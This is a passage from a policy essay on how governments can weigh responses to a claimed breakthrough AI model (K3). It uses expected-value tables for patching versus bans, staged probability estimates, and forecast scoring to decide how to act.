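In the hospital example this is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 percent. Patching fits these numbers fairly well. Installing security updates sooner than planned requires some overtime and perhaps an evening without certain systems, and most of the updates would have been necessary anyway. But if the claim is true, one break-in during the wait could shut a hospital for weeks.

By contrast, suppose a ban on a foreign company's models would also prevent 10 units of harm over a year if the claim behind it were true, but would cause 15 if the claim were false, because customers would have to rebuild their products and the other government might retaliate. If the claim has a 20 percent chance of being true, the ban's expected benefit is 2 units and its expected harm is 12. The case for an immediate ban is even weaker if a reliable test will be ready in a month. If the harm is spread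 evenly over the year, waiting for the test would give up only a twelfth of the 10 units, or about 0.8.

| Decision | Harm avoided by acting now (*H*) | Cost of a false alarm (*C*) | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch now | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Ban now, if no test is coming | 10 | 15 | 60% |
| Ban now, if a reliable test is a month away | 0.8 | 15 | 95% |

The numbers are invented, but a wide range of other values gives the same pattern. The faster and more reliable official testing becomes, the weaker the case for drastic action before the results arrive. A government with no prospect of a test may have to act on much weaker evidence. This difference is a better reason to fund evaluators than any single finding they have published.

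Governments tend to underestimate how hard a trade restriction is to undo. In April 2025 the American government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. In July the government said it would allow the sales again, but Chinese authorities were soon discouraging companies from buying the chips, and the trade didn't come back.

*p* is the hardest number to estimate, but past launches can help. Mowshowitz lists nine Chinese releases between R1 and K3, from Manus to GLM-5.2, that caused or could have caused a similar alarm. He considers many of them good models but thinks none fundamentally changed the game. A common rule of thumb adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to such a record, which gives the next release a 1 in 11 chance of changing the game. That chance is far too low to justify a ban and is about the break-even point for patching.

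But the case for patching depends on whether attackers can use the model, not on those odds of parity. Attackers could use K3, at least against weakly defended networks, even though the headline claim was wrong.

False alarms also do more harm when they are frequent. Those nine releases came in about a year and a half, and if a ministry ordered emergency patching after each one, hospitals would soon ignore its orders. It would do better to reserve emergency orders for systems exposed to the internet and long overdue for updates.

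The American search for radioactive debris is a good model for what to do when a threat seems unlikely. The flights cost little compared with the nuclear programme they were used to monitor, caused little provocation, and would have done no harm if the Soviets had taken until 1953 to test a bomb. The equivalent for AI is to prepare accounts, servers and test sets before the next launch.

### Staged judgements

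A government doesn't have to choose between silence and a final verdict. It can give an early judgement with a probability attached and revise it as evidence arrives. For K3, a careful analyst might have written something like this:

| Date in July | New evidence | K3 is level with the best American models overall | K3 can attack a weakly defended network by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Moonshot's scores and its admission that K3 trails | 10% | 40% |
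| 17 | Third place on the Artificial Analysis index, weak results in mathematics | 3% | 40% |
| 23 | Joint cyber assessment | 2% | 98% |

These probabilities are illustrative, and they are easier to choose in hindsight. Still, they show why a single overall verdict would have been a bad guide to action. That week's evidence made parity look less likely and an attack on a small network much more likely. Under the rule, the first day's 40 percent estimate would already have justified early patching, while the parity estimates never came close to justifying a ban.

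Analysts should state probabilities as numbers because words are too vague. In 1951, American intelligence warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped run the office that wrote the warning, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. American intelligence agencies now have a standard scale, on which "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent.

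A ministry can also use numerical forecasts to find out whose judgement to trust. One simple method is to write each outcome as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false, subtract it from the forecast and square the difference. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gave parity a 90 percent chance on 16 July would score 0.81, and one who gave it 10 percent would score 0.01. A single good score could be luck, so the ministry should compare analysts' average scores over many launches.

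Each judgement also needs an expiry date. For a fast-moving laboratory such as Moonshot, a capability finding should probably stand for no more than three months without review, and any new release should prompt an earlier review.
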